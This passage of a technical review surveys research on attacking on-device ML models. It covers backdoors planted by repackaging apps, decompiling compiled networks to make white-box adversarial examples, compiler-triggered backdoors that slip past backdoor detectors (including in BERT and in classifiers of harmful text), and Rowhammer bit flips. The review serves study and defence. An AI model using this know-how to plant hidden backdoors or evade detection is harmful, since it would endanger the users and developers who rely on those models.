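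The backdoor was demonstrated in three apps. A traffic-sign reader misidentified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a no-stopping sign. A face recognition app identified a person holding the trigger as someone else, and an app that reads banknotes to blind people announced a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

Of the 62 failures, 34 were apps that resisted repackaging, for example by not running when a check of their own signature failed. In the other 28, the prototype could not read the model or did not support its type of input. Li and colleagues expected to overcome most of these with more engineering. They considered the signature checks the only protection in the apps that was effective against this version of the attack.

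### Retraining after conversion

DeepPayload leaves an obvious sign in the altered model, a second branch that runs from input to output. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) avoid this by changing only the weights and leaving the operators and connections as they were. They convert the app's model, whose weights are frozen, into a trainable form, much as REOM does, then retrain it on poisoned images and convert it back. Retraining requires suitable images, which they collected using the class names they found in the apps.

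Wei and colleagues also replace the fixed visible trigger with steganography, which hides a message inside something that looks ordinary. A separate network hides a short text in each picture as a faint pattern that depends on the picture, so triggered images share no visible patch that a defender could look for.

They started with 38,387 apps from Google Play and a Chinese store. Only 66 of these contained models of the kinds they wanted, and the 66 apps yielded 89 models. Forty of those classified images. They understood the inputs and outputs of 11 well enough to attack them, so even open models often remained unusable. The table gives the averages for these 11 models, along with a measure of visibility from a separate test on ImageNet pictures:

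| Attack | Correct on clean images | Attack success rate | Similarity to the clean image (PSNR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.22% | | |
| BadNets, white square | 90.83% | 95.34% | 15.04 dB |
| Fixed faint noise | 90.98% | 95.64% | 20.94 dB |
| DeepPayload, handwritten T | 87.90% | 83.88% | 19.72 dB |
| Hidden text | 91.15% | 96.38% | 26.40 dB |

The paper's abstract reports a 12.50% improvement over DeepPayload, which is the difference in percentage points between 96.38% and 83.88%. Most of this gain seems to come from retraining the models rather than from the new trigger, because BadNets, with a plain white square as its trigger, did almost as well once Wei and colleagues could retrain the models.

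The comparison also puts DeepPayload at a disadvantage. Wei and colleagues rebuilt it with the handwritten T, the weakest of the three triggers in the original paper. Their version also greatly reduced the accuracy of some models. In a preliminary test on standard networks, ResNet50 lost 36.7 percentage points of clean accuracy, whereas Li and colleagues had measured a loss of 0.9 points for the same architecture. Wei and colleagues suggest that the addition may disturb how deep networks extract features. That is hard to reconcile with the published design, in which the original network runs unchanged. A loss of that size would require the detector to raise a false alarm on about half of all clean pictures. The detector may have received pixel values on a scale it had not been trained for, since standard networks use different image preprocessing, but neither paper tests this.

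Wei and colleagues assessed stealth in two ways. They pointed out that the model's structure does not change, and they measured how closely a triggered picture resembles the clean one. Their first measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between the two pictures. Higher values mean greater similarity. For pixels from 0 to 255, 26.40 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 12 per pixel, and DeepPayload's 19.72 to about 26. The hidden text is therefore much fainter than the handwritten letter, but it is not faint by the standards of adversarial examples, for which Mądry and colleagues allowed a change of at most 8. The second measure, MS-SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales, with 1 for identical images. It gave 0.932 for the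 hidden text and 0.927 for the fixed noise, which is hardly a difference.

Neither measure shows whether a defender would find the backdoor, and Wei and colleagues ran no detection software on the altered models or the triggered images. Image similarity is also an odd way to judge DeepPayload, whose trigger is meant to be a real object in front of a camera, such as a handwritten letter. The hidden pattern, by contrast, has to be calculated for each picture and added to it. The method Wei and colleagues adapted was designed to survive printing and photography, but they tested the backdoor only with digital images.

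### Getting the altered app to a victim

Both backdoor papers assume that the attacker can replace the model in the victim's app, but neither tests a way to do so. Li and colleagues controlled the apps they altered and ran. The 54 apps therefore show that many developers did not check their models, but not that an attacker could reach those apps' users.

App signing is the first obstacle. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) notes that Android accepts only apps with a valid certificate signed by the developer. If the model is part of the app package, changing it invalidates the original signature, and an attacker without the developer's private key has to sign the package with a different one. Android can still install the result as a new app, but not normally as an update to the genuine one. This is possible because a signature identifies the signer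 without showing that the signer is honest. The attacker would have to persuade the victim to install the altered copy, probably from outside the official store, and the copy must also get past any signature check inside the app.

Google's Play Protect service also scans the apps on Android devices for malware, wherever they came from, but it is unclear how well this would work against an altered model. Li and colleagues submitted their altered apps to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, and none reported a problem. They had expected this, since such programs mostly look for suspicious code and DeepPayload does not change the app's code. They did not test Google's own review.

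Some apps download their models after installation or keep them in storage that other apps can reach, so the package signature does not protect those models. Li and colleagues name both practices as possible weaknesses but did not examine them because they are hard to study on a large scale. A backdoor could also enter earlier, through a public model that a developer adopts in good faith and then signs as part of a genuine app. Nayan and colleagues report that one model appeared in more than 80 apps, so one backdoored model could affect many apps. This is the supplier problem from BadNets, and the attacker would not need to alter any app.

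Huang and colleagues argue that access to a model on a phone does not by itself make an attack on the whole system possible. They go further and call manipulating inputs and repackaging apps "impracticable and detectable" once an app is on users' devices. This seems too strong as a general rule, because it assumes that the user is the victim. The 54 apps included one for parental control, one that records attendance and one that confirms that patients have taken their medicine. The user may want to deceive such an app, and already controls both the model file and what is in front of the camera. That user doesn't have to deliver anything to a victim, so the remaining obstacles are the checks made by the app and any server it reports to.

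## Recovering models from executables and attacking the copy, 2022 to 2026

Compiling a model turns it into machine code, removing the readable file that made phone apps such easy targets. In 2022, Wu and colleagues wrote that no dedicated decompiler for compiled networks existed. They built one, DnD, while Liu and colleagues were working on another, BTD. NeuroScope and NeuroDeX followed in 2025. All four tools recover the structure of a compiled network, and all but NeuroScope also recover its weights. The DnD, BTD and NeuroScope papers also report using what the tools recovered to attack a model.

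### Why machine code looked safe

Ordinary decompilers are little help with a compiled network. They reduce each convolution to nested loops and turn instructions that process several numbers at once into long runs of bit operations. Wu and colleagues show the decompiled code of one convolution that TVM had compiled for an Arm processor and Glow for an x86 processor, and the two listings have almost nothing in common. A convolution with a different grid size looked different again, even with the same compiler and processor, because these compilers write a separate function for each operator and tailor it to that operator's dimensions. An analyst therefore can't find convolutions by searching for a fixed pattern of instructions.

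The mathematics is harder to disguise. Suppose a compiler has fused a convolution, its bias and a ReLU into one function. Every number that this function produces is

y = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x are inputs, the w are weights and b is the bias. The compiler can do the multiplications in any order, do several at once, and store the weights wherever it suits the processor. But it must multiply the same pairs and add up the same products, or the network would give different answers. Liu and colleagues derived such formulas for convolutions from Glow, from TVM without optimization and from TVM with full optimization. The machine code differed drastically, but the formulas were nearly the same. Glow's had an extra max, which is what a fused ReLU looks like in a formula.

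An analyst can also work out a layer's size from its formulas. In the small digit classifier described earlier, the first layer has 128 outputs, each a sum of 784 products, so the layer turns 784 numbers into 128. The program doesn't record these sizes explicitly.

Compiled networks are also simpler than most programs, because an image classifier normally runs every operator on every image, whereas what a word processor does depends on what the user types. A single run therefore shows the whole network, which is why BTD can work with one meaningless image. Liu and colleagues rebuilt most of their recovered networks in PyTorch and recompiled them into executables that behaved like the originals. Ordinary decompilers rarely produce C code that compiles again.

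### What the tools recover

A model decompiler has to find the type of each operator, the connections between operators, the dimensions and the weights. The connections are the easiest to find, because two operators are connected if one reads the numbers the other wrote. The weights are in the program as ordinary numbers, but the compiler may have rearranged them, so the tool has to work out their order. None of the tools recovers training settings such as the learning rate, because the finished network doesn't use or contain them.

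The tools differ most in how they identify operators. DnD derives a formula from the code and compares it with templates, one for each kind of operator. BTD uses a classifier trained on machine code, then uses formulas to recover the dimensions and the order of the weights. NeuroDeX gives the decompiled code to a large language model and combines its output with observations of the running program.

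In *NEUROSCOPE* (2025), Wu, Zou and colleagues identify each operator mainly from the numbers that enter and leave it, rather than from its code. A ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into zero on any processor. They generated 1.2 million artificial input-output pairs, 100,000 for each of 12 operator types, and trained their recogniser on 80% of them. It identified the operator correctly for 98.13% of the held-out pairs. Its main weakness was confusing average pooling with max pooling, which both shrink an image by replacing each small patch with a single number.

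NeuroScope can therefore handle programs in which one general function performs every convolution and a separate file describes the network. DnD excludes such programs on the grounds that the file usually reveals the model. That is true of documented formats such as TFLite, but some chip makers use their own formats. NeuroScope recovers only the architecture, not the weights.

| Tool | Processors | Compilers | Test material | Fidelity of the copy |
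| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DnD | x86 and two Arm instruction sets | Glow, TVM | 15 executables, 3 models | Same label on all 10,000 inputs tried per executable |
| BTD | x86 | Glow, TVM, NNFusion, with and without full optimization | 65 executables, 8 models | 59 correct, with matching labels and confidence scores |
| NeuroScope | Three small boards, two with accelerators | Makers' own toolkits | 4 known models on two boards, 1 unknown model on the third | Architecture only, identical in 92% to 100% of attempts |
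| NeuroDeX | x86 and 64-bit Arm | Glow, TVM, with and without full optimization, and quantized TVM | 96 executables, 12 models | Near-identical without quantization, 72% average agreement with it |

The tests behind the last column vary in strictness. Wu and colleagues tested DnD's copies on 10,000 inputs but compared only their labels with those of the originals. They also found every architecture identical. For image classifiers, Liu and colleagues used 100 images, one from each of 100 classes, and required both the labels and the confidence scores to match. Li and colleagues applied this stricter test to NeuroDeX's copies, using 500 inputs for most models.

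DnD's test networks were small, with between 6,000 and 3.4 million weights. Wu and colleagues found that DnD could build templates for 59 of the 70 operators in a collection of 37 popular models, enough to cover 30 of those models completely. They based this estimate on operator counts and decompiled only three models. BTD handled much larger networks, including VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights.

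Compiler optimizations caused most of BTD's trouble. All six of its failures came from one network, ResNet18, under TVM. In the three executables without optimization, BTD calculated that one convolution had 8.44 filters. It detected the error using a rule that dimensions must be whole numbers, then used the sizes of the neighbouring operators to correct the number to 128. In the three fully optimized executables, it misread the order of about 73,000 weights in one convolution and did not detect the error. Liu and colleagues corrected this by consulting the original model, which an attacker would not have, to confirm that the rest of the copy was right.

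Li and colleagues write that DnD does not handle compiler optimizations effectively. This seems too harsh, since DnD did separate convolutions and ReLUs that the compiler had fused. Liu and colleagues say, more mildly, that the DnD paper does not explore optimizations in much depth.

NeuroDeX's results cover the widest range of settings. Of its 96 executables, 88 were not quantized. Li and colleagues report that all 88 yielded nearly identical models once they had fixed the errors. Inceptionv1 compiled with Glow was a partial exception. The recovered model matched the original network, but its confidence scores differed somewhat from the executable's, and the model and executable chose the same label for 96.4% of inputs. Li and colleagues attribute these differences to precision lost in compilation.

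NeuroDeX initially recognised 99.22% of operators in TVM executables and 97.62% in Glow ones. Half of its mistakes followed no pattern, and a person had to find and correct them by reading the decompiled code. The perfect scores therefore depended partly on a skilled analyst.

### A dispute over operator recognition

Liu and colleagues reported that BTD's classifier recognized nearly all operators, with 100% accuracy for Glow and at least 98.15% for ResNet18 under TVM. Li and colleagues dispute these numbers because they found that 57.9% of BTD's training data for TVM, and 18.3% for Glow, also appeared in its test data. After removing the shared examples and retraining the classifier with its default settings, they measured average accuracies between 54.86% and 80.4%, depending on the compiler version and optimization level. The worst result was 2.94%, for MobileNetv2 under a fully optimized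 version of TVM. NeuroDeX scored between 86% and 100% on the same executables.

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent overlap between training and test data by keeping their test networks out of the training set. This was probably not enough, because different networks often contain identical operators, such as a ReLU of the same size, which a compiler turns into the same code.

The overlap matters less when the target is a standard network, which many developers use. A tool already trained on most of the operators has an advantage on such targets, so BTD's original figures may be fairly realistic for them. The retrained classifier's results are a better estimate for networks with unusual dimensions.

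BTD also uses rules to catch the classifier's mistakes. For instance, if the classifier labels a function as including a ReLU, the function's formula must contain a max. Liu and colleagues report that these rules corrected every recognition error in their tests. Li and colleagues accept that BTD's copies become exact once the operators are right, but point to the time this takes. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how much work recovery requires, not whether it is possible.

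The two teams also disagree about new compiler versions. Liu and colleagues obtained the same results with versions released over about two years, and expected this to continue because compiler developers seldom change the relevant parts. Of 4,292 changes to TVM in that period, 121 concerned code generation for ordinary processors, and only three of those were substantial. But BTD used a separately trained classifier for each version. When Li and colleagues applied a classifier trained on one version to executables from another, it did poorly. An attacker would therefore need to know which version the developer used.

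### Quantized models

NeuroDeX was the only one of the four tools tested on models that a compiler had quantized. The executable for a quantized model contains integers, and the tool has to find the scale that converts them back into approximate weights. TVM can use one scale for the entire network or choose separate scales after running sample data. With separate scales, Li and colleagues could not reliably distinguish the scale from other multiplications in the optimized code, so the recovered weights of each layer were wrong by an unknown factor.

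NeuroDeX estimated these factors from the executable's outputs for 5,000 images, while keeping the recovered weights fixed. It therefore needs more than the single arbitrary input that is enough for other executables, but estimating the factors is much easier than training a whole network. A network with the correct architecture that was given the same 5,000 images but none of the recovered weights agreed with the executable on at most 0.6% of labels, which shows how much information the whole-number weights still hold.

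The copies and the executables chose the same top label for 72% of inputs on average. The paper's abstract calls this rate "accuracy", but it doesn't measure how often either one is right. With separate scales, agreement was at least 73.0% for all four models, and the executable's choice was among the copy's five most likely classes at least 96.4% of the time. With a single scale, agreement fell as low as 26.4%.

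The copies of MnasNet and MobileNetv2 were the weakest. Both networks have far fewer weights than the two larger networks in the test and are more sensitive to errors in the scale. Compact networks like these are popular on phones and other small devices, where developers also have the most reason to quantize. Eight executables from one compiler are too few to show how well recovery works for such models in general.

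### Attacks with the recovered models

The DnD experiment shows most clearly what a recovered model adds to an attack. Wu and colleagues installed a small image classifier on a microcontroller board, read the program out through the board's debug port and recovered the model. They altered 1,000 random CIFAR-10 pictures by running projected gradient descent (PGD) on the recovered copy. For comparison, they altered the same pictures with a black-box attack from a public software library. The classifier on the board correctly labelled 88.4% of the original pictures, 57.3% of the black-box versions and 11.4% of the versions made with the recovered model, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

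Both attacks limited perturbations to 0.03. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the limit applies to each pixel, as is usual with PGD, this is about 8 brightness steps out of 255, the same limit used in much of the research on CIFAR-10 defences.

Liu and colleagues measured speed instead of accuracy, giving each attack 20 minutes against ResNet18 on ImageNet photographs. PGD on the recovered model produced 34,780 adversarial examples, or about 29 per second. A black-box method from 2019, which could only query the executable, produced 228, or about one every five seconds.

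The NeuroScope experiment shows what an attacker gains from the architecture alone. The target was a closed-format classifier that came with a chip maker's software. It classified 74.4% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures correctly. NeuroScope recovered a structure that matched MobileNetv2, although the researchers had no original to check it against. They further trained a public MobileNetv2 on the target's outputs for the 1,000 pictures, then used it to make adversarial examples. In this grey-box attack, the attacker knows the structure but not the weights. For the black-box comparison, they did the same with ResNet-50, a different architecture.

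| Experiment | Limit | Using what the tool recovered | Black-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DnD, full model | 0.03 | 11.4% still correct | 57.3% still correct |
| NeuroScope, architecture only | 0.01 | 61.2% still correct | 63.8% still correct |
| NeuroScope, architecture only | 0.1 | 37.6% still correct | 49.9% still correct |
| NeuroScope, architecture only | 0.3 | 23.0% still correct | 35.6% still correct |
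| BTD, full model | 0.3 | 34,780 examples in 20 minutes | 228 examples in 20 minutes |

BTD's result is weaker evidence than DnD's, although it looks the most dramatic. Its limit of 0.3 is ten times DnD's and lets every pixel change by up to 76 of 255 brightness steps. Changes this large can be justified for handwritten digits, but not for photographs, where they are easy to see. In NeuroScope's figures, even a substitute with the wrong architecture cut accuracy from 74.4% to 35.6%, which suggests that success at this limit proves little.

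The number of examples also depends on speed, so recovery may not explain all of the difference. The researchers attacked the recovered ResNet18 in PyTorch on a graphics card, which can process many images at once, whereas TVM had compiled the executable for an ordinary processor.

The attacked program was ResNet18 compiled by TVM with full optimization, the one combination that BTD could not recover correctly by itself. In describing the attack, Liu and colleagues do not say whether they used the faulty copy or the one they had corrected with the original model. They also do not mention testing the finished pictures on the executable, as the DnD team did on its board. These omissions would hardly matter if the copy were correct, because it would produce the same outputs as the executable. But the faulty copy had about 73,000 weights in the wrong order, so some pictures might fool it and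 not the original.

DnD's experiment avoids most of these problems, but it covers one small network on one board. Each comparison in the three papers also uses only one black-box method, and the DnD paper does not report how many queries or how much time its black-box method used. A better black-box attack might have narrowed the gap. The attacked models were image classifiers without any reported defence, and such models usually fail almost completely against a white-box attack. The experiments therefore show that recovery gives attackers access to the usual white-box methods, but not how a network trained to resist those methods would perform after recovery.

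Architecture alone seems to help much less than the full model. Knowing it made a difference of 2.6 percentage points at a limit of 0.01 and about 12 points at the two larger limits. In the DnD comparison, which included the weights, the difference was 46 points at a limit between the two smallest of these. The two comparisons used different networks and attacks, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The NeuroScope comparison may also overstate the value of the architecture. Nobody outside the company knows how it trained its model, and if it started from public MobileNetv2 weights, the substitute shared more than an architecture with the target.

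### How exact the copy must be

Li and colleagues cite DeepFool as one possible attack on a recovered model, but they attack none of their 96 executables, which leaves a gap in the evidence on quantized models. An attacker might not need a perfect copy, since adversarial examples often transfer between similar networks, but nobody has reported how well they transfer from a copy that agrees with the target on 72% or 26% of labels.

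*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It studies a different way to recover the weights, by measuring a chip's power consumption while the network runs, which also produces inexact copies. It compared attacks that used an exact copy, the approximate copies, and a substitute trained separately for the same CIFAR-10 task. Attacks using the substitute did worse than those using the exact copy, as in earlier research. Attacks using the approximate copies did as well as those using the exact one when the copies were made from 5,000 or 20,000 power recordings, depending on the assumed relation between the chip's data and its power use.

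Small errors in the weights therefore do not prevent an attack. But these approximate copies also matched the target's accuracy on unaltered images, which NeuroDeX's weakest copies probably would not. The quantized models with separate scales are closer to this case than those with a single scale. The power measurements worked better on VGG-11, where 20,000 recordings were enough to reach the original accuracy, than on ResNet-18, where even 200,000 did not give a full extraction.

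There is no comparable evidence for backdoors. None of the four teams plants one, though Li and colleagues cite two papers on them. Recovery can also help defenders. Wu and colleagues list searching a compiled network for existing backdoors as one use of DnD, because some detection methods need the weights.

### Where recovery stops

All four tools were built for unprotected programs. Obfuscation could defeat operator recognition, as Li and colleagues acknowledge for NeuroDeX. In 2022, the DnD team knew of no obfuscated compiled networks. Encrypted code is outside DnD's scope unless the analyst can obtain the decrypted version.

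Accelerators are a more common obstacle. Many devices run part of a network on a graphics processor or a neural processing unit, and the makers of these chips often keep the details of the instructions secret. DnD and BTD need software that can interpret each instruction, so they cover only ordinary processors. Many programs can also run the network on the device's main processor in case the accelerator is unavailable, and the NeuroScope researchers used this fallback to observe the network's operators. On systems without it, they could observe only the inputs and outputs of a whole group of operators.

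Unfamiliar operators cause smaller gaps. DnD's formulas cannot express sorting, searching or networks with internal loops. NeuroScope does not support the transformer block, the basic unit of large language models.

Li and colleagues knew of no mature way to compile a large language model into a single executable for a small device. The software usually used to run these models optimizes the calculations and loads the weights from a separate file. Someone who can read that file can get the weights without a decompiler, although an undocumented format or encryption may still make this difficult. A compiled transformer would be difficult for NeuroDeX because the compiler splits each attention step into many simpler operators. Li and colleagues believe the tool's main components would still work, but they expect that adapting it would take a lot of effort.

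BTD recovered three small language models, including one that produces text character by character. The compilers were a bigger problem than the decompiler, because most of the compiler versions Liu and colleagues tried either crashed on two of these models or produced executables that gave wrong answers.

### What language models do to the cost

Recovery already took fairly little computing time. BTD processed its 65 executables in 60 hours, less than an hour each on average. Expertise was the larger requirement. Liu and colleagues estimated that adding support for a new operator takes several hours for a simple operator and several days for a complex one, and that correcting a stubborn error requires someone who knows both neural networks and x86 machine code. Adding an operator to NeuroScope takes one or two days of work.

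NeuroDeX offers early evidence that language models may speed up model recovery. In Li and colleagues' comparison on four networks, it took 41 to 305 seconds to identify the operators and their dimensions, while BTD took 93 to 4,329 seconds. On average, BTD took 2.8 times as long for optimized TVM executables and 12.8 times as long for Glow. These times exclude the initial decompilation and rebuilding the model. Part of the speedup comes from NeuroDeX's lighter program analysis rather than from the language model.

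The more important saving is in preparation, because BTD needs a classifier for every compiler version, while NeuroDeX uses a general-purpose language model with no special training for the task. The language model does need to be capable enough. Li and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o and tried four other models on three networks. On Glow executables, GPT-4.1 recognised at least 97% of operators, but the small GPT-4o mini recognised only 31% to 37%.

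All of these language models are now well behind the best available. Stronger ones should make fewer of the random mistakes that an analyst had to correct, and could probably do much of the work of correcting the rest and supporting new operators. None of the four papers measures this, but it is fairly clear that the skill required is falling and that a developer should not count on the difficulty of reading machine code to protect a model for long. Even a stronger language model cannot restore the information that quantization has rounded away, and an attacker still has to obtain the program. In the DnD experiment, the program came from an open debug port, which a manufacturer can close.

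## Changing a model during or after compilation, 2022 to 2025

Planting a backdoor requires changing what the victim runs, and none of the four teams that built model decompilers tried this. Other researchers have altered compiled networks, mostly by changing the compiler, the model a developer is about to compile, or the memory of the machine that runs the compiled program.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, classifies backdoors in a network's structure by how and when the attacker adds them. Backdoors in compiled models can also be classified this way, as long as the classification includes what the attacker must control.

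| When the model's behaviour changes | What the attacker must control | What researchers demonstrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During compilation | The compiler | A backdoor |
| During compilation | A model that the developer downloads and compiles | A backdoor |
| While the program runs | Another program on the same machine | Sabotage |
| After release | The victim's copy of the program | An equivalent replacement, without a backdoor |

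### A compromised compiler

A developer who trains a network on clean data and inspects every weight still has to trust the compiler. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified a copy of TVM so that it added a backdoor to every model it compiled. The backdoor existed only in the compiled program, not in the source model or its weights. The computer scientist Ken Thompson had already described in 1984 how a compiler could hide a flaw in programs whose source code contains none.

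ImpNet places a small check beside the network and a switch that returns the attacker's answer when the check succeeds. The check is an exact test for a fixed pattern of repetition in the input, such as a text in which the word "and" recurs at particular distances. DeepPayload uses much the same arrangement, but its check is a trained detector for an object in a photograph, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

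In one example, a classifier flags a threat to blow up buses as harmful but passes a reworded version with seven correctly spaced uses of "and". If each use can come up to nine words or word fragments after the last, there are

9⁷ ≈ 4.8 million ≈ 2²²

possible patterns. Clifford and colleagues searched a copy of Wikipedia for theirs and found no match. For images, they used a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with three colour values each. Every value either equals a chosen number or differs from it by one brightness step, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns and a change too faint to see.

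Clifford and colleagues claim in their introduction that a defender who knows the style of trigger still can't find it by trying inputs. This is convincing for images but less so for text, because a patient defender who had guessed the word and the range of spacings could test 4.8 million patterns on a fast classifier.

Clifford and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% for both images and text, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. These results follow almost directly from the design, because the backdoor checks for an exact match and otherwise passes on the original network's answer unchanged. Requiring an exact match also makes the trigger fragile. A pattern of single brightness steps would be unlikely to survive being photographed, and Clifford and colleagues accept that JPEG compression or random noise could disable this version. They suggest sturdier triggers but leave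 them to future research. DeepPayload's lower success rates came from real photographs, so they are not comparable with ImpNet's.

The paper describes three ways ImpNet could reach a victim. A developer might download a precompiled model, or install a prebuilt compiler without checking its source code. An attacker might hide the backdoor in code contributed to an open-source compiler, for instance to support a new chip. Clifford and colleagues did not try any of these on real developers. As evidence that tampered tools do reach people, they mention a malicious component that got into PyTorch. Childress and colleagues date the incident, which did not involve a backdoored model, to December 2022.

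### Looking inside an infected program

Clifford and colleagues then opened an infected program in an ordinary decompiler. The program ran to tens of thousands of lines and contained the language model BERT, which their altered TVM had compiled for an x86 processor. The program's top-level structure showed no differences, but one function below that level made three additional calls to test for the trigger, which added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000.

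The three new functions had descriptive names, one of which mentioned a sliding window. Clifford and colleagues argue that such names would not be enough to identify a backdoor, and that an attacker who distributes the finished program could remove them. The decompiler already showed only generic names for 114 functions in the program they examined, so three more would be hard to notice.

They conclude that finding the backdoor in a compiled model is "intractable in general, but possible with prior knowledge of the precise attack". The inspection supports the second claim better than the first, because the people who inspected the program had built the backdoor and knew what a clean version should contain. They did not give the program to an independent analyst, which would have been a fairer test of how well the backdoor was hidden.

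Clifford and colleagues also designed a version that would be harder to find by reading the code, because its outcome would depend on the timing of two parallel calculations. This version remains a proposal because it did not work in TVM, which at the time ran those calculations one after the other.

### Why the order of addition matters

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked whether an official, unmodified compiler could turn an apparently harmless model into a backdoored one. Their attack, DcL-BD, exploits the small rounding differences that compilation introduces.

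Computers usually store a network's numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and they round after each operation. The effect is easier to see with a machine that keeps only three digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

In the first line, each 0.4 is too small to change 100. In the second, the two small numbers are added first, and their sum is large enough to change the result. So (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), although they are equal in ordinary arithmetic. The same thing happens in the real format. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding 2 once gives 16,777,218.

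Compilers reorder calculations all the time, because a different order is often faster. Chen and colleagues give the example of a compiler that replaces

((0.1 · x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1 · x + 0.2

The two expressions are algebraically equal, but the computer rounds at different points. Different processors also group long sums differently, which has a similar effect. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used two types of Nvidia graphics processor to add up 10,000 products that should total exactly 1. One processor returned 0.99999994 and the other 0.99999905.

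The small numerical differences that compilation introduces are normally harmless. Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers (TVM, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch's own) and compared each original with its compiled version on 100 random inputs. The scores never matched exactly, but they differed by less than one millionth, and the top label was always the same.

They use this to distinguish three standards that a compiler might meet. The compiled model could match the original's scores on every possible input, its labels on every possible input, or its labels on every tested input. Compilers fail to meet the strictest standard and normally meet the weakest. Testing cannot check the middle one because there are far too many possible images, and DcL-BD exploits inputs that the developer has never tried.

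### A model that turns bad when compiled

In DcL-BD, the attacker trains a model and publishes it. A developer downloads it, tests it, finds nothing wrong and compiles it with an official compiler. The attacker has no access to the developer's computer, but normally has to know which compiler and type of processor the developer will use.

The attack works because some steps in a network, such as the ReLU, behave like thresholds. If a number just before a ReLU lies extremely close to zero, the rounding decides whether the result is exactly zero or slightly positive. DcL-BD creates this situation at an early layer and trains the later layers to respond strongly to the difference. The signal appears only when the image contains the trigger and the model has been through the compiler:

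| | Before compilation | After compilation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | Normal answer | Normal answer |
| Image with trigger | Normal answer | Attacker's answer |

Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with the same three compilers on a CPU and a GPU, for a total of 36 combinations. Before compilation, the models gave triggered images the attacker's label 0.6% to 10.8% of the time, about as often as guessing would. After compilation, the rate was exactly 100% in 20 combinations, at least 99.88% in another 12, and just under 97% in the remaining four, which all used the same network. The abstract rounds these results up to a 100% success rate.

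On clean images, the original and compiled models chose the same label at least 99.91% of the time. The attack lowered accuracy by up to three percentage points compared with an ordinarily trained model. A developer who downloads the altered model would struggle to notice the drop because they would have no clean version for comparison.

Before compilation, Chen and colleagues also scanned the models with four published backdoor detectors. The detectors gave them scores similar to those of clean models, whereas a conventional backdoor stood out. The trigger did not yet affect the model's answers, so the detectors had little to find.

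The attack's success can depend on which compiler and processor the developer uses. A backdoor prepared for one combination didn't always work on the others, though in one case it succeeded every time on all the combinations tested. Chen and colleagues also deliberately built a model whose backdoor worked 99.79% of the time on one combination and only at chance level on the other five. An attacker who guesses the compiler or processor wrong may therefore publish a harmless model. The main experiments used a single version of each compiler, so they don't show how often a compiler update would break the attack.

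In smaller tests, DcL-BD worked every time with two more compilers. It also worked 99% of the time on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that Chen and colleagues used to classify text and program code.

Möller and colleagues later altered image classifiers so that a particular picture got one label on one graphics processor and a different label on another. With a single target picture, this succeeded more than 90% of the time for nearly all pairs of processors. The exception was a pair with identical hardware that differed only in whether a virtualisation layer was active. For one of the three networks, that pair gave identical results. The success rate fell as they added target pictures, and with five the attack no longer worked reliably. The attack is also much narrower than DcL-BD because it has no trigger that an attacker can add to new pictures.

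*FloatDoor* (2026) extends the idea to large language models, with a backdoor that responds to the computing platform and can work on arbitrary inputs. The paper groups DcL-BD with attacks that stay dormant until the user quantizes, compiles or retrains the model.

### Unplanned flips in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for "natural triggers" in models that nobody had tampered with. They took the 100 most downloaded models that suited their study from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and compiled them with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor. For each model, they used gradients to search for an image that made the model's two highest scores almost equal, then checked whether the compiled version labeled that image differently from the original.

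When it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values for as long as the label still changed at least 80% of the time. The remaining pixels were the natural trigger. They found a natural trigger in 31 of the 100 models.

The triggers found in 31 popular models are not evidence of backdoors, because nobody put them there and the person who finds one can't freely choose the resulting answer. The model already scored two labels almost equally, and rounding changed which one scored higher. The triggers are also large. In one example, Chen and colleagues could replace 25,373 pixels, which is about half the image if it had the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

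The result has more in common with adversarial examples than with backdoors, since the researchers used the model's gradients to craft the inputs. An ordinary adversarial example is more useful to an attacker who has those gradients, because it can produce a confident wrong answer whichever compiler is used. The result shows that compiled and original models can disagree in practice, and that passing a test before compilation doesn't guarantee the same behaviour afterwards. It is not evidence of how often anyone has planted a backdoor.

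### Flipping bits in a running program

A finished program can change in memory even if nobody writes to its file. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and reading one row of cells many times in quick succession can change bits in the rows next to it. This effect, called Rowhammer, allows someone running an ordinary program on a shared machine to corrupt another program's memory without permission to write there.

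Earlier researchers had used such faults to damage a network's weights, which usually required knowing the weights. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, first posted in 2023 and later revised, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind DcL-BD) targeted the program's instructions instead. The attacker then needs to know only the network's architecture, because the same compiler produces similar code for networks with the same architecture, whatever their weights. About half of the vulnerable bits in one executable were also vulnerable in two others whose networks had the same architecture but were trained on different data.

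The group searched for vulnerable bits in 16 executables compiled with TVM and Glow, 15 of them classifiers and one an image generator. They counted a bit in a classifier as vulnerable if flipping it alone reduced the classifier to random guessing without crashing the program. The executables averaged 16,599 vulnerable bits each, and about 2% of the code bits they examined were vulnerable. In one ten-class classifier, flipping a single bit reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 11.0%.

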